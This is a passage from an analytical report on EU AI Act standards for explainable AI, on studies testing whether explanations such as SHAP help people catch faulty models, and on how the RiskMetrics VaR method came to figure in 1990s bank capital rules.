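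The presumption also extends only to the legal requirements that a standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard to Article 17. The consumer group ANEC, which helped write the standard, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that it also addresses human oversight. Following EN 18286 could show at most that a firm has routines for arranging oversight, since the oversight requirements in Article 14 have a separate standard that JTC 21 has not finished. ANEC's description could still tempt a firm to cite EN 18286 as proof that its staff can interpret a model's output.

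The refused loan applicant is worse served, because the Commission's request covers the requirements on high-risk systems and their providers but not her right to an explanation under Article 86. Even when JTC 21 has delivered everything the Commission requested, a bank will have no harmonised standard for what its explanation to her should contain.

### What ISO/IEC TS 6254 contains

TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in September, is the closest thing to an official international list of explanation methods. Its introduction offers "approaches that stakeholders can use to comply with regulatory requirements", a convenient phrase for a compliance team to cite.

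The document first sets out, in Clause 6, the objectives of ten kinds of stakeholder. These include developers, auditors, "AI subjects" such as the bank's applicant, and "relevant authorities", which include regulators. Developers may want to find faults, while a service provider may want to show that it complies with the law. Clause 7 then covers an AI system's life cycle from conception to retirement, and includes a part on evaluating explanations.

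Clause 8 classifies explanation methods by their properties. Some of these properties concern the reader's needs, such as her expertise and how complete and deep the explanation should be. Others concern the explanation's form, which may be numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based or interactive. There are also technical constraints, such as how general a method is, with Kernel SHAP being more general than TreeSHAP.

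Clause 9 is the catalogue of methods. The right-hand column below applies each group to the bank's lending model.

| Group of methods | Kinds listed | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Error analysis, ablation and others | Study the applicants the model misjudges, or remove an input and see what changes |
| Post hoc methods | Local and global | Produce a SHAP chart |
| Inherently interpretable components | Legible models, models with explicit knowledge and others | Use a scorecard |
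| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Multi-step processing, rationales produced alongside the output and others | Split the model into stages that staff can check separately |
| Data explanation | No subdivisions | Describe the past loans that trained the model |

Post hoc methods, which include SHAP and LIME, take up about nine of the catalogue's 25 pages, more than any other group. Inherently interpretable components take up about seven.

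The definitions may matter more than the catalogue. In a late draft from March 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) defined an explanation as a way of expressing either a *rationale* or a *justification* so that people can understand it. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification identifies information that would be sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not that information affected it.

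Suppose the bank's model refused the applicant because of her postcode, though her debts alone would have justified a refusal. "Your debts are too high" would then be a justification and not a rationale, but it would still count as an explanation under the draft definition. The European Court's ruling on the GDPR entitles her to the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so the bank could meet the draft definition and still break the law.

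The same draft defines a more useful idea, *behavioural accuracy*, which is how well the system's real decisions match what an explanation leads people to expect. A bank could measure it by showing staff the explanations for 100 applicants, asking them to predict each decision and counting the correct predictions. The definition does not set a minimum score.

The warnings are in Annex C, a four-page section at the end. In the draft, its headings cover human cognitive biases, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and how firms communicate explanations. One of the biases is *over-interpretation*. For example, a manager might see that a recent move added 4 points to the applicant's risk and conclude that moving house causes people to default, which the chart can't show. *Excessive persuasion* can occur when a polished chart leads a loan officer to accept a refusal she should have questioned.

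Annex C is "informative", which in a standard means it contains no requirements. A firm can cite TS 6254 for its choice of method and leave out the annex, much as an analyst can file a Google chart without Google's warning about it.

### A catalogue read as a menu

TS 6254 describes methods and guides people in choosing them, but it sets no threshold that a firm could fail to meet. The committee had reasonable grounds for leaving one out. The document covers every industry, and a threshold that suited credit scoring might be useless for medical images. Researchers also have no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct.

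A narrower standard could still set a figure. Blattner and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test would suit lending, because it measures how often the model would accept someone who closely matches a refused applicant on the reasons given. If a standard had capped that share at 10%, raw SHAP would have passed on both the complex models and the logistic regression, while LIME would have failed on both. The 10% limit is arbitrary, but so are many limits in engineering standards, and a bank would at least know that it needed to replace LIME.

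Without a figure, a compliance team can open clause 9 of the catalogue, find the group that includes the software it already runs, and write that its method is "in line with ISO/IEC TS 6254". That would be true, but the team would have skipped the earlier clauses on who needs the explanation and why. It might then file a local SHAP chart for an examiner who needs to understand the model as a whole.

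The catalogue could also have the opposite effect, because it lists scorecards and error analysis alongside post hoc methods. An examiner who sees the citation can ask which stakeholder the bank had in mind and why it rejected an interpretable model. A bank that has worked through the document in order will be able to answer. TS 6254 is little more than a year old, and how firms use it will depend heavily on whether examiners ask these questions.

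European standards bodies can refer to an international standard or adopt it in full, so JTC 21 could bring parts of TS 6254 into a harmonised standard. Any methods it took from the voluntary catalogue would then become part of a route to compliance.

### Transparency standards from ISO/IEC and the IEEE

ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy of the information an organisation can disclose about an AI system. DIN's *Information technology* (2024), a project page from the German standards body, explains that the taxonomy describes what each item means and how it is relevant to different stakeholders. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* shows that CEN put the text to a formal vote as a European standard in the summer of 2025.

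Common labels make it easier to compare two suppliers' documents, or to notice that one has left out its training data, but they do not make the contents accurate. A supplier could use a misleading SHAP chart to fill in the entry on how its model works and still have used the taxonomy correctly.

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, took a more demanding approach in IEEE 7001, its 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users and accident investigators. A system can therefore score well for one group and badly for another, and a buyer can specify a minimum level for each. IEEE 2894, the association's 2024 guide to explainable AI, is closer to TS 6254 because it offers a framework without a pass mark. Following either IEEE document does not give a firm a presumption of conformity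 with the AI Act.

### What the European drafts could require

JTC 21 has divided draft European standard (prEN) 18229, its "AI trustworthiness framework", into three parts: logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, July 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists them in that order. Older documents use the number prEN 18229-2 for a draft on accuracy and robustness, so a firm that cites that number should check which text it has.

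The logging draft went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists an English version of the human oversight draft, dated September 2026. In October, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, still listed every standard except EN 18286 as in development.

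The public summaries of the transparency and oversight drafts are almost identical. They say that each draft covers "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", applies to every sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives this description for the transparency draft. Unlike TS 6254, both drafts include requirements that a firm could fail to meet. Neither summary mentions SHAP, LIME or any other explanation method.

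The Commission's criteria give a better idea of what the final texts could look like. Before citing a standard, its officials will assess it using a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Tests must be reproducible and let a firm demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

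A clause telling providers to "use a suitable explanation method" would score poorly on this checklist, as would a catalogue like TS 6254. A clause requiring a SHAP chart with a stated baseline and random seed would score much better, even if the chart misled the person who had to act on it. JTC 21 could therefore meet the demand for precision by choosing the calculation that is easiest to repeat.

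Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a firm's competence or resources. This could push in the same direction, because a provider can add a chart to a screen and an auditor can confirm that it is there, while it is mostly the bank that decides whether its loan officer has the training and time to overrule the model. The Commission evidently doesn't apply this criterion rigidly, since it cited EN 18286, which is about how organisations run themselves. For human oversight, it would be better to require the provider to test whether typical users can spot the system's errors. A chart that helps nobody would fail this test, and the result is at least partly a property of the product.

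### Six late drafts and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes what their technical boards called exceptional measures, adopted at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, the draft skips the formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

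The most serious objection to this is that, under the October decision, comments on a draft that skips the vote have to wait for the standard's next version. The ordinary procedure lets a committee change the text between the enquiry and the vote. When the vote is skipped, a consumer group could convince everyone that a required explanation misleads people and still see the faulty text published first. Choosing only experts who were already active also favours organisations that could afford to be active.

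CEN-CENELEC answered that the drafts would go back to the working groups for final comments and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. National bodies can still stop a draft at the enquiry, and the Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard. These safeguards should stop a text that contradicts the Act, but they are less likely to stop one that meets the Act's wording with a weak method, because the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content that fits the law.

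Legislators also postponed the duties on high-risk systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

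The second recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Legislators postponed binding duties partly because firms did not have these standards, even though they are formally voluntary. This is strong evidence that firms and governments expect to depend heavily on whatever JTC 21 writes. For general-purpose models, the Commission has not requested standards and points instead to a separate code of practice.

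If the standards remain late or turn out badly, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but might fill gaps with guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the public to know which organisations the experts worked for, which clients consultants represented and what happened at meetings. It also wanted a better balance of interests on the committee.

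The Commission defends the involvement of company experts on practical grounds. Turning "sufficiently transparent" into a technical test takes people who have built AI systems, and most of them work in industry. Companies will also be the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 had to follow the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, AI providers could not take part, and the committee would lose knowledge it needs.

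The Commission also disputed the charge of dominance. In a survey that JTC 21's inclusiveness group began in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the Commission has no official statistics on the experts' affiliations and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. An "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, which is what the complainant wanted disclosed. The number of experts from each group also does not show who writes the text or has time to attend every meeting.

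Consumer groups, unions and small firms are represented on the committee. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286. The EU funds some of this work. It gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but those sums cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. The Commission's evaluation found that such organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of expertise in standardisation.

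The need for expertise is a convincing reason to keep company experts on the committee, but it does not justify keeping their employers secret, because publishing a list of affiliations would not exclude anyone. The Commission gave other reasons for the secrecy. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but the Commission argued that a draft is not yet law and that releasing working papers would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

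On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews the content of standards (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and suggested how.

The secrecy would matter most if a final standard named a particular explanation method. IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have published or sold explanation toolkits, and an expert from any such company might recommend a method because it works, because it is familiar or because the company already supplies it. Outsiders could test the method, but without the committee's minutes and its members' affiliations, they could not learn who proposed it or which alternatives the committee rejected.

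## Whether these explanations help people find a faulty model

Under the AI Act, a bank's loan officers must be able to interpret a credit model's output correctly, and the bank may file SHAP charts to show that they can. But the charts support oversight only if the officers catch more of the model's mistakes with them than without. Researchers can test this by giving two groups of people a model with known faults, showing an explanation to only one group, and counting the faults each group finds.

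Overall accuracy can rise even when a reviewer catches fewer of a model's errors. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Without explanation charts, she accepts 80 of the right ones and rejects 4 of the wrong ones, so she makes 84 correct decisions. With the charts, she accepts 88 of the right ones and rejects 2 of the wrong ones, so she makes 90 correct decisions but catches half as many errors.

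### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

A medical trial described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* came close to this design. The researchers recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states and showed them short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. For some patients, they also saw an AI model's estimate, which the researchers had deliberately biased in half of those cases. About half of the clinicians also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on.

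Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The researchers estimated the benefit of explaining the biased model at 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The best estimate is therefore that explanations recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy, but they may have recovered none of it or more than half.

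The explanations exposed the fault. According to the University of Michigan, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians were shown this evidence and mostly did not act on it, so a more faithful explanation would probably not have solved the problem.

Smaller medical studies have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. If the researchers had compared only unaided readings with readings that used both, they might have credited the explanation with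 a gain that came mostly from the prediction.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports more promising results in a study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, users' average confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without them. When it was right, their confidence rose more with explanations. Overseers need explanations to have this effect, but the standard errors were large, and a drop in confidence does not always lead to a better diagnosis.

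### Seeing how the model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people correct a model better when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as the amount it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used two inputs for some participants and eight for others.

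The model added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers used this weakness to test participants with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Anyone who saw the coefficients could have worked out that the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the prediction. Yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who did not (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

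People who saw the two-input model's coefficients were better at guessing what it would predict, so they did understand it. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those shown the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

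A bank could easily adopt both ideas by asking loan officers for their own judgement before showing them the score, and by flagging unusual applicants. The participants were members of the public estimating apartment prices, so trained loan officers might do better. But the result probably extends to SHAP charts of simple models, because a linear model's SHAP values depend directly on its coefficients.

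### Faults that nobody suspects

A bank rarely knows in advance what is wrong with its model. A common fault is reliance on a *spurious cue*, which predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. One example is a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to rely on such cues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

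They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: SmoothGrad, a feature attribution method for images; TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a concept the user has named; or the training examples that most influenced a result. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

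| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method was effective without a warning, because no unwarned group clearly rejected the faulty model. That may be slightly harsh, since people without explanations rated the sound and faulty models equally, while those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty one a point lower. A reviewer who gives a model 3 out of 5 might ask more questions or might approve it. Only warned people using TCAV gave a rating as low as 2, and TCAV can test for a cue only if someone thinks to name it.

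In separate tests without human readers, attribution maps highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it. They could not reliably show that a model relied on a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post hoc methods may detect unsuspected cues, though its scores rate the methods rather than how well people use them. Adebayo and colleagues used only images in their tests, so the results are only indirect evidence about SHAP charts of a credit model.

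### How data scientists read the plots

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence about standard toolkits. The researchers built six common problems into an exercise using American census data. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average. Developers often fill in missing values with the average, but here it made the model's predictions of high income jump at age 38.

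Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data and the model, using either SHAP or InterpretML's interpretable model. The researchers asked questions that pointed towards each problem, but only four participants noticed the fault with age, and only one noticed that three labels all meant "federal employee". On average, they found about two and a half of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and decided it "makes sense". Another admitted they didn't fully understand SHAP values but took comfort in the fact that SHAP was "a pretty popular tool". If other professionals think the same way, a toolkit's popularity can make its users less careful.

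Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them doctored charts, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. That group had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and no less willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for use.

People using InterpretML read their plots more accurately than people using SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were doctored. Three members of the research team, Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, had helped create InterpretML, so they had an interest in that result. But the team registered the comparisons in advance, which limited its freedom to pick favourable ones afterwards.

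### When a language model describes the chart

Some firms now use language models to turn SHAP values into prose. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), members of the public found such narratives more convincing in 93.2% of cases. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from SHAP, LIME and other methods, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The gains were largest among people with the least experience of such charts. The experiment measured only perceptions, so it cannot show whether the added trust was justified.

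*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Language models wrote the explanations by describing the model's SHAP values, and readers with and without them did five tasks. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. In one task, the researchers had corrupted some of the model's inputs, and readers had to identify the unreliable forecasts. Readers without the explanations caught 30% of the bad forecasts, while those with them caught 15%.

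The prose accurately described the SHAP values, but those values explained a forecast made from corrupted data. The fluent description apparently made the bad forecast seem reasonable. Prose written for a different week also raised readers' confidence about as much as the correct prose did, though both effects were small.

However, the readers in Lukassen and colleagues' study were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both well behind the best models of late 2026. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that human readers might behave differently. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people each judge 20 cases with help from GPT-4o's predictions. The cases concerned a person's income or whether a student would pass a class. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation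 than when it gave only a prediction, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because they also followed its wrong predictions more often. GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, not SHAP values, so the experiment covers the effect of fluent prose but not the whole process a bank would use.

The best counter-example is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With only the AI's answers to help them, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations written by a language model, both figures rose, to 89.2% and 47.5%, though people still failed to recover from more than half of the wrong answers.

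The difference may be that readers can check some explanations more easily than others. Someone answering an LSAT question can compare each step of the explanation with the text. A loan officer who reads that an applicant's recent move added 4 points of risk has nothing similar to compare it with, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant would default.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OCBC, a bank in Singapore, already uses to look for money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on the proceeds of fraud. The system calculates SHAP values for each suspicious customer, and a language model describes the ten largest for an analyst. The share of alerts that analysts confirmed rose from 61% to 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Analysts also said the written descriptions made their work less demanding.

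OCBC replaced a set of fixed rules with a machine-learning model at the same time, which could account for the whole improvement. The analysts who confirmed the alerts had also read a narrative making the case against each customer, so persuasive writing could raise the confirmation rate even if detection did not improve. OCBC could test this by hiding the narrative for a random half of alerts and comparing the analysts' verdicts with later police seizure orders.

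### How seldom researchers test explanations on people

Most explanation methods have much less evidence from studies with people than this. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 used phrases in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128 had conducted one, or 0.7% of all the papers.

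That figure is probably too low. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but not "user study", a common name for this kind of work. The abstracts of the papers by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Adebayo, Kaur and their colleagues contain none of the search phrases, so the search would probably have missed all three. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%.

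The quality of the tests is also a problem. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some used only two or three experts, and many just asked people whether they thought the method was explainable. So fewer than 128 must have measured whether people caught more errors. A compliance officer can easily find a published paper to support almost any explanation method, but probably not one showing that the method helps someone in her position.

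### What a developer can do that an examiner cannot

The tools have had successes, mostly when used by people who build or study models. Adebayo and colleagues recall that Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, one data scientist looked at the plots and asked the question the planted fault should have prompted: "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?"

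Suppose a bank's developer sees that an obscure field called "status code" dominates a SHAP plot of the whole credit model. She learns that staff fill it in only after a customer defaults, so the model will perform much worse on new applicants, for whom the field is still blank. She deletes the field, retrains the model and checks how far its accuracy falls. Later, a plot shows the model predicting higher risk for people with higher incomes. She varies the income of a few hundred applicants, confirms the pattern and finds that someone coded the column backwards.

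In both cases, the developer saw something suspicious in the chart and used the data and the model to test her suspicion. An examiner who receives a finished chart can have the same suspicion but cannot test it without the bank's help. The bank also chose the cases, method and baseline for the chart. According to Adebayo and colleagues, confirming that a model relies on a visible cue requires running the attribution on inputs that contain the cue, which the examiner may not have.

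None of these experiments compared developers with examiners directly. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had both the data and the model and still missed most of the problems, so access lets people look for faults but does not ensure that they find them.

An examiner could narrow the gap by asking the bank to test whether its explanation charts help staff find a faulty model. The bank could plant a fault in a copy of its model and ask 40 staff to review the copy, giving charts to half of them. If 12 of the 20 with charts rejected it, against 5 of the 20 without, the examiner would have some reason to think the charts helped. If both groups rejected it equally often, the bank could still use the charts for other purposes, but it should not count them as a safeguard against faulty models.

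### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes avoiding post hoc explanations when the stakes are high. As Kaur and colleagues summarise her argument, such explanations may not faithfully represent what the model does. A scorecard or a short decision tree avoids this risk.

Interpretable models can be less accurate, which is the usual objection to using them. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) accept that this may happen with complex data that has many inputs, but they also cite finance research that found the loss of accuracy to be fairly small. In Kaur and colleagues' census exercise, InterpretML's model scored 0.907 for accuracy, against 0.904 for the opaque model that SHAP explained. That fits InterpretML's earlier results on ordinary tables of data. The objection is stronger for images, audio and free text, where a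 short list of readable inputs may leave out most of the useful information.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter to a bank. Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals and found that they required a system to be accurate and compliant before they would consider anything else. Someone who wants a bank to switch to an interpretable model will therefore have to show that it is about as accurate as the current model on the bank's own data.

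Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments are a more serious challenge to Rudin's proposal, because participants who saw the model's actual coefficients were worse at spotting its large mistake than those who didn't. A readable model removes doubts about whether the explanation is faithful, but people can still overlook the model's mistakes.

However, those participants were pricing one apartment at a time. An examiner reviewing the same model has time to study the $350,000 coefficient and work out on paper what price the model would give a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, even if the firm has never priced one. With an opaque model, she would have to ask the firm to run the case.

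## Bank risk: how a free measurement tool entered capital rules

Value at risk, or VaR, is an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its trading positions over a set period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $2 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. In October 1994 the American bank J.P. Morgan published its VaR method, RiskMetrics, and gave away the data needed to run it. Fifteen months later, international supervisors agreed that banks could use their own VaR models to calculate part of their required capital.

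The supervisors' own papers suggest that SHAP mattered less than the order of events implies. Told in that order, the story is a warning that regulators may write a free tool into the rules once it has spread through an industry.

### What J.P. Morgan gave away

The release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and a free data set covering roughly twenty markets, according to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics*. The data may have been the more valuable part, because few small firms could have assembled it themselves. Every day, users could download 328 volatilities (how widely a price swings) and 53,628 correlations (how closely two prices move together), according to WatersTechnology's *Morgan' Riskmetrics Crunches Numbers On Suns ... For Now*. There are 53,628 pairs among 328 items, so J.P. Morgan was supplying a correlation for every pair.

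RiskMetrics updated each volatility daily with a short formula:

$$\sigma_t^2=\lambda\,\sigma_{t-1}^2+(1-\lambda)\,r_{t-1}^2$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is today's volatility estimate, $\sigma_{t-1}$ is yesterday's estimate and $r_{t-1}$ is yesterday's price change. J.P. Morgan's standard value of $\lambda$ for daily data was 0.94. If the estimate was 1% and the price then fell 5%, the new estimate is the square root of 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25, or about 1.56%. The estimate therefore rises after a shock and falls again in calm months, when a bank may be building up positions that later lose money.

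The correlations determine how far positions offset each other. Two positions of $50 million, each with a volatility of 1%, have a combined standard deviation of $0.77 million if their correlation is 0.2. If they move in lockstep, as prices sometimes do in a panic, the combined figure is $1 million.

### VaR before RiskMetrics

Regulators were using a crude form of VaR well before 1994. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) describes a 1975 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that made American securities firms deduct a percentage of the value of their holdings when they calculated their capital. The SEC apparently took the percentages from those that banks applied to securities held as collateral. In 1980 it recalculated them from past returns, so that they would cover a firm's losses over 30 days with 95% confidence.

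Securities firms had to report these calculations every quarter. They began using the reports to assess their own risks, and soon adapted the SEC's measure to do so. One firm told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 1985 that its version had 27 categories for US Treasury securities alone. By 1993, Holton writes, a fair number of financial firms had their own VaR measures.

On this account, banks influenced a regulator, the regulator's rule influenced securities firms, and the firms' practice then helped shape the next rule. The first step is the least certain, because Holton was still asking readers in 2002 how far industry practice had influenced the SEC. But a history that starts in 1994 leaves out the regulator's part in creating the practice that regulators later accepted.

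### How far RiskMetrics caused the rule

In April 1993, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors and central banks from the large economies, proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks must hold against falls in market prices. Its 1995 paper *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* records the banks' objections that the formula ignored the most accurate techniques, gave too little credit for diversification and did not fit their own systems.

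The Committee therefore studied the banks' models in 1994. In the second half of the year, fifteen banks calculated the VaR of the same test portfolio of about 350 positions. The raw results varied widely, but slightly over half were reasonably close after the Committee allowed for ambiguities in the portfolio and different ways of handling options. Some banks had used a few months of past prices and others several years.

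RiskMetrics appeared while this work was under way, so it cannot explain why the work began. The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) says the main feature of the 1995 proposal was "to respond to the industry's request" to use in-house models. Large banks had already received similar advice from their peers. American Banker's *Landmark Derivatives Guide By Group of 30 Credited for Keeping Industry* credits a 1993 report by the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers and officials, with the first systematic recommendations on managing the risks of derivatives.

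RiskMetrics, the free method, would not have met the new rule at its standard daily setting. The Committee required an effective price history of at least one year, but with $\lambda$ at 0.94, about 99% of the weight falls on the last 75 trading days, or three and a half months. RiskMetrics also used 95% confidence and a one-day period, while the Committee chose 99% and ten days.

RiskMetrics spread VaR beyond the large trading banks to smaller financial institutions, ordinary companies and investors. In 1997 the SEC made VaR one of three ways listed companies could disclose their market risks. MSCI calls RiskMetrics the benchmark for measuring financial risk. MSCI now owns the product, so it has an interest in saying this, but the description fits how widely people used it. The release of RiskMetrics may also have made the Committee's decision easier to defend by showing outsiders what a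 VaR model was.

The banks' lobbying explains the 1996 rule better than the free download does. Likewise, if a supervisor ever wrote SHAP into a rule, firms' comments on the draft would be much better evidence of the cause than the number of firms running the library.

### The rule in numbers

Under the 1996 amendment, a bank with an approved model had to hold capital equal to the previous day's VaR or three times the average VaR over the preceding sixty business days, whichever was higher. The VaR had to cover a ten-day period at 99% confidence. Banks could calculate a one-day figure and multiply it by 3.16, the square root of ten, but for options the Committee allowed this only temporarily.

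For a $100 million position with a steady daily volatility of 1%, and price changes that follow a normal distribution, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A normal distribution has 1% of its outcomes more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. One-day VaR is therefore 2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million.
2. Ten-day VaR is 3.16 times that, or $7.37 million.
3. The capital requirement is three times the ten-day figure, or $22.1 million.

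Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* reports that some people argued for a multiplier of one for banks with demonstrably accurate models, which would have cut the requirement to $7.37 million. The Committee kept the multiplier at three, reasoning that extreme price moves are more common than a normal distribution implies and that the past can be a poor guide because volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. It also said that models miss exceptional events and intraday trading, and that many simplify option pricing.

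The Basle Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) added a quarterly test in which a bank counts its *exceptions*, the days over the past 250 or so trading days on which it lost more than its one-day VaR. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three. The last column applies the result to the $100 million position.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital required |
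|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | $22.1 million |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40–3.85 | $25.1–28.4 million |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | $29.5 million |

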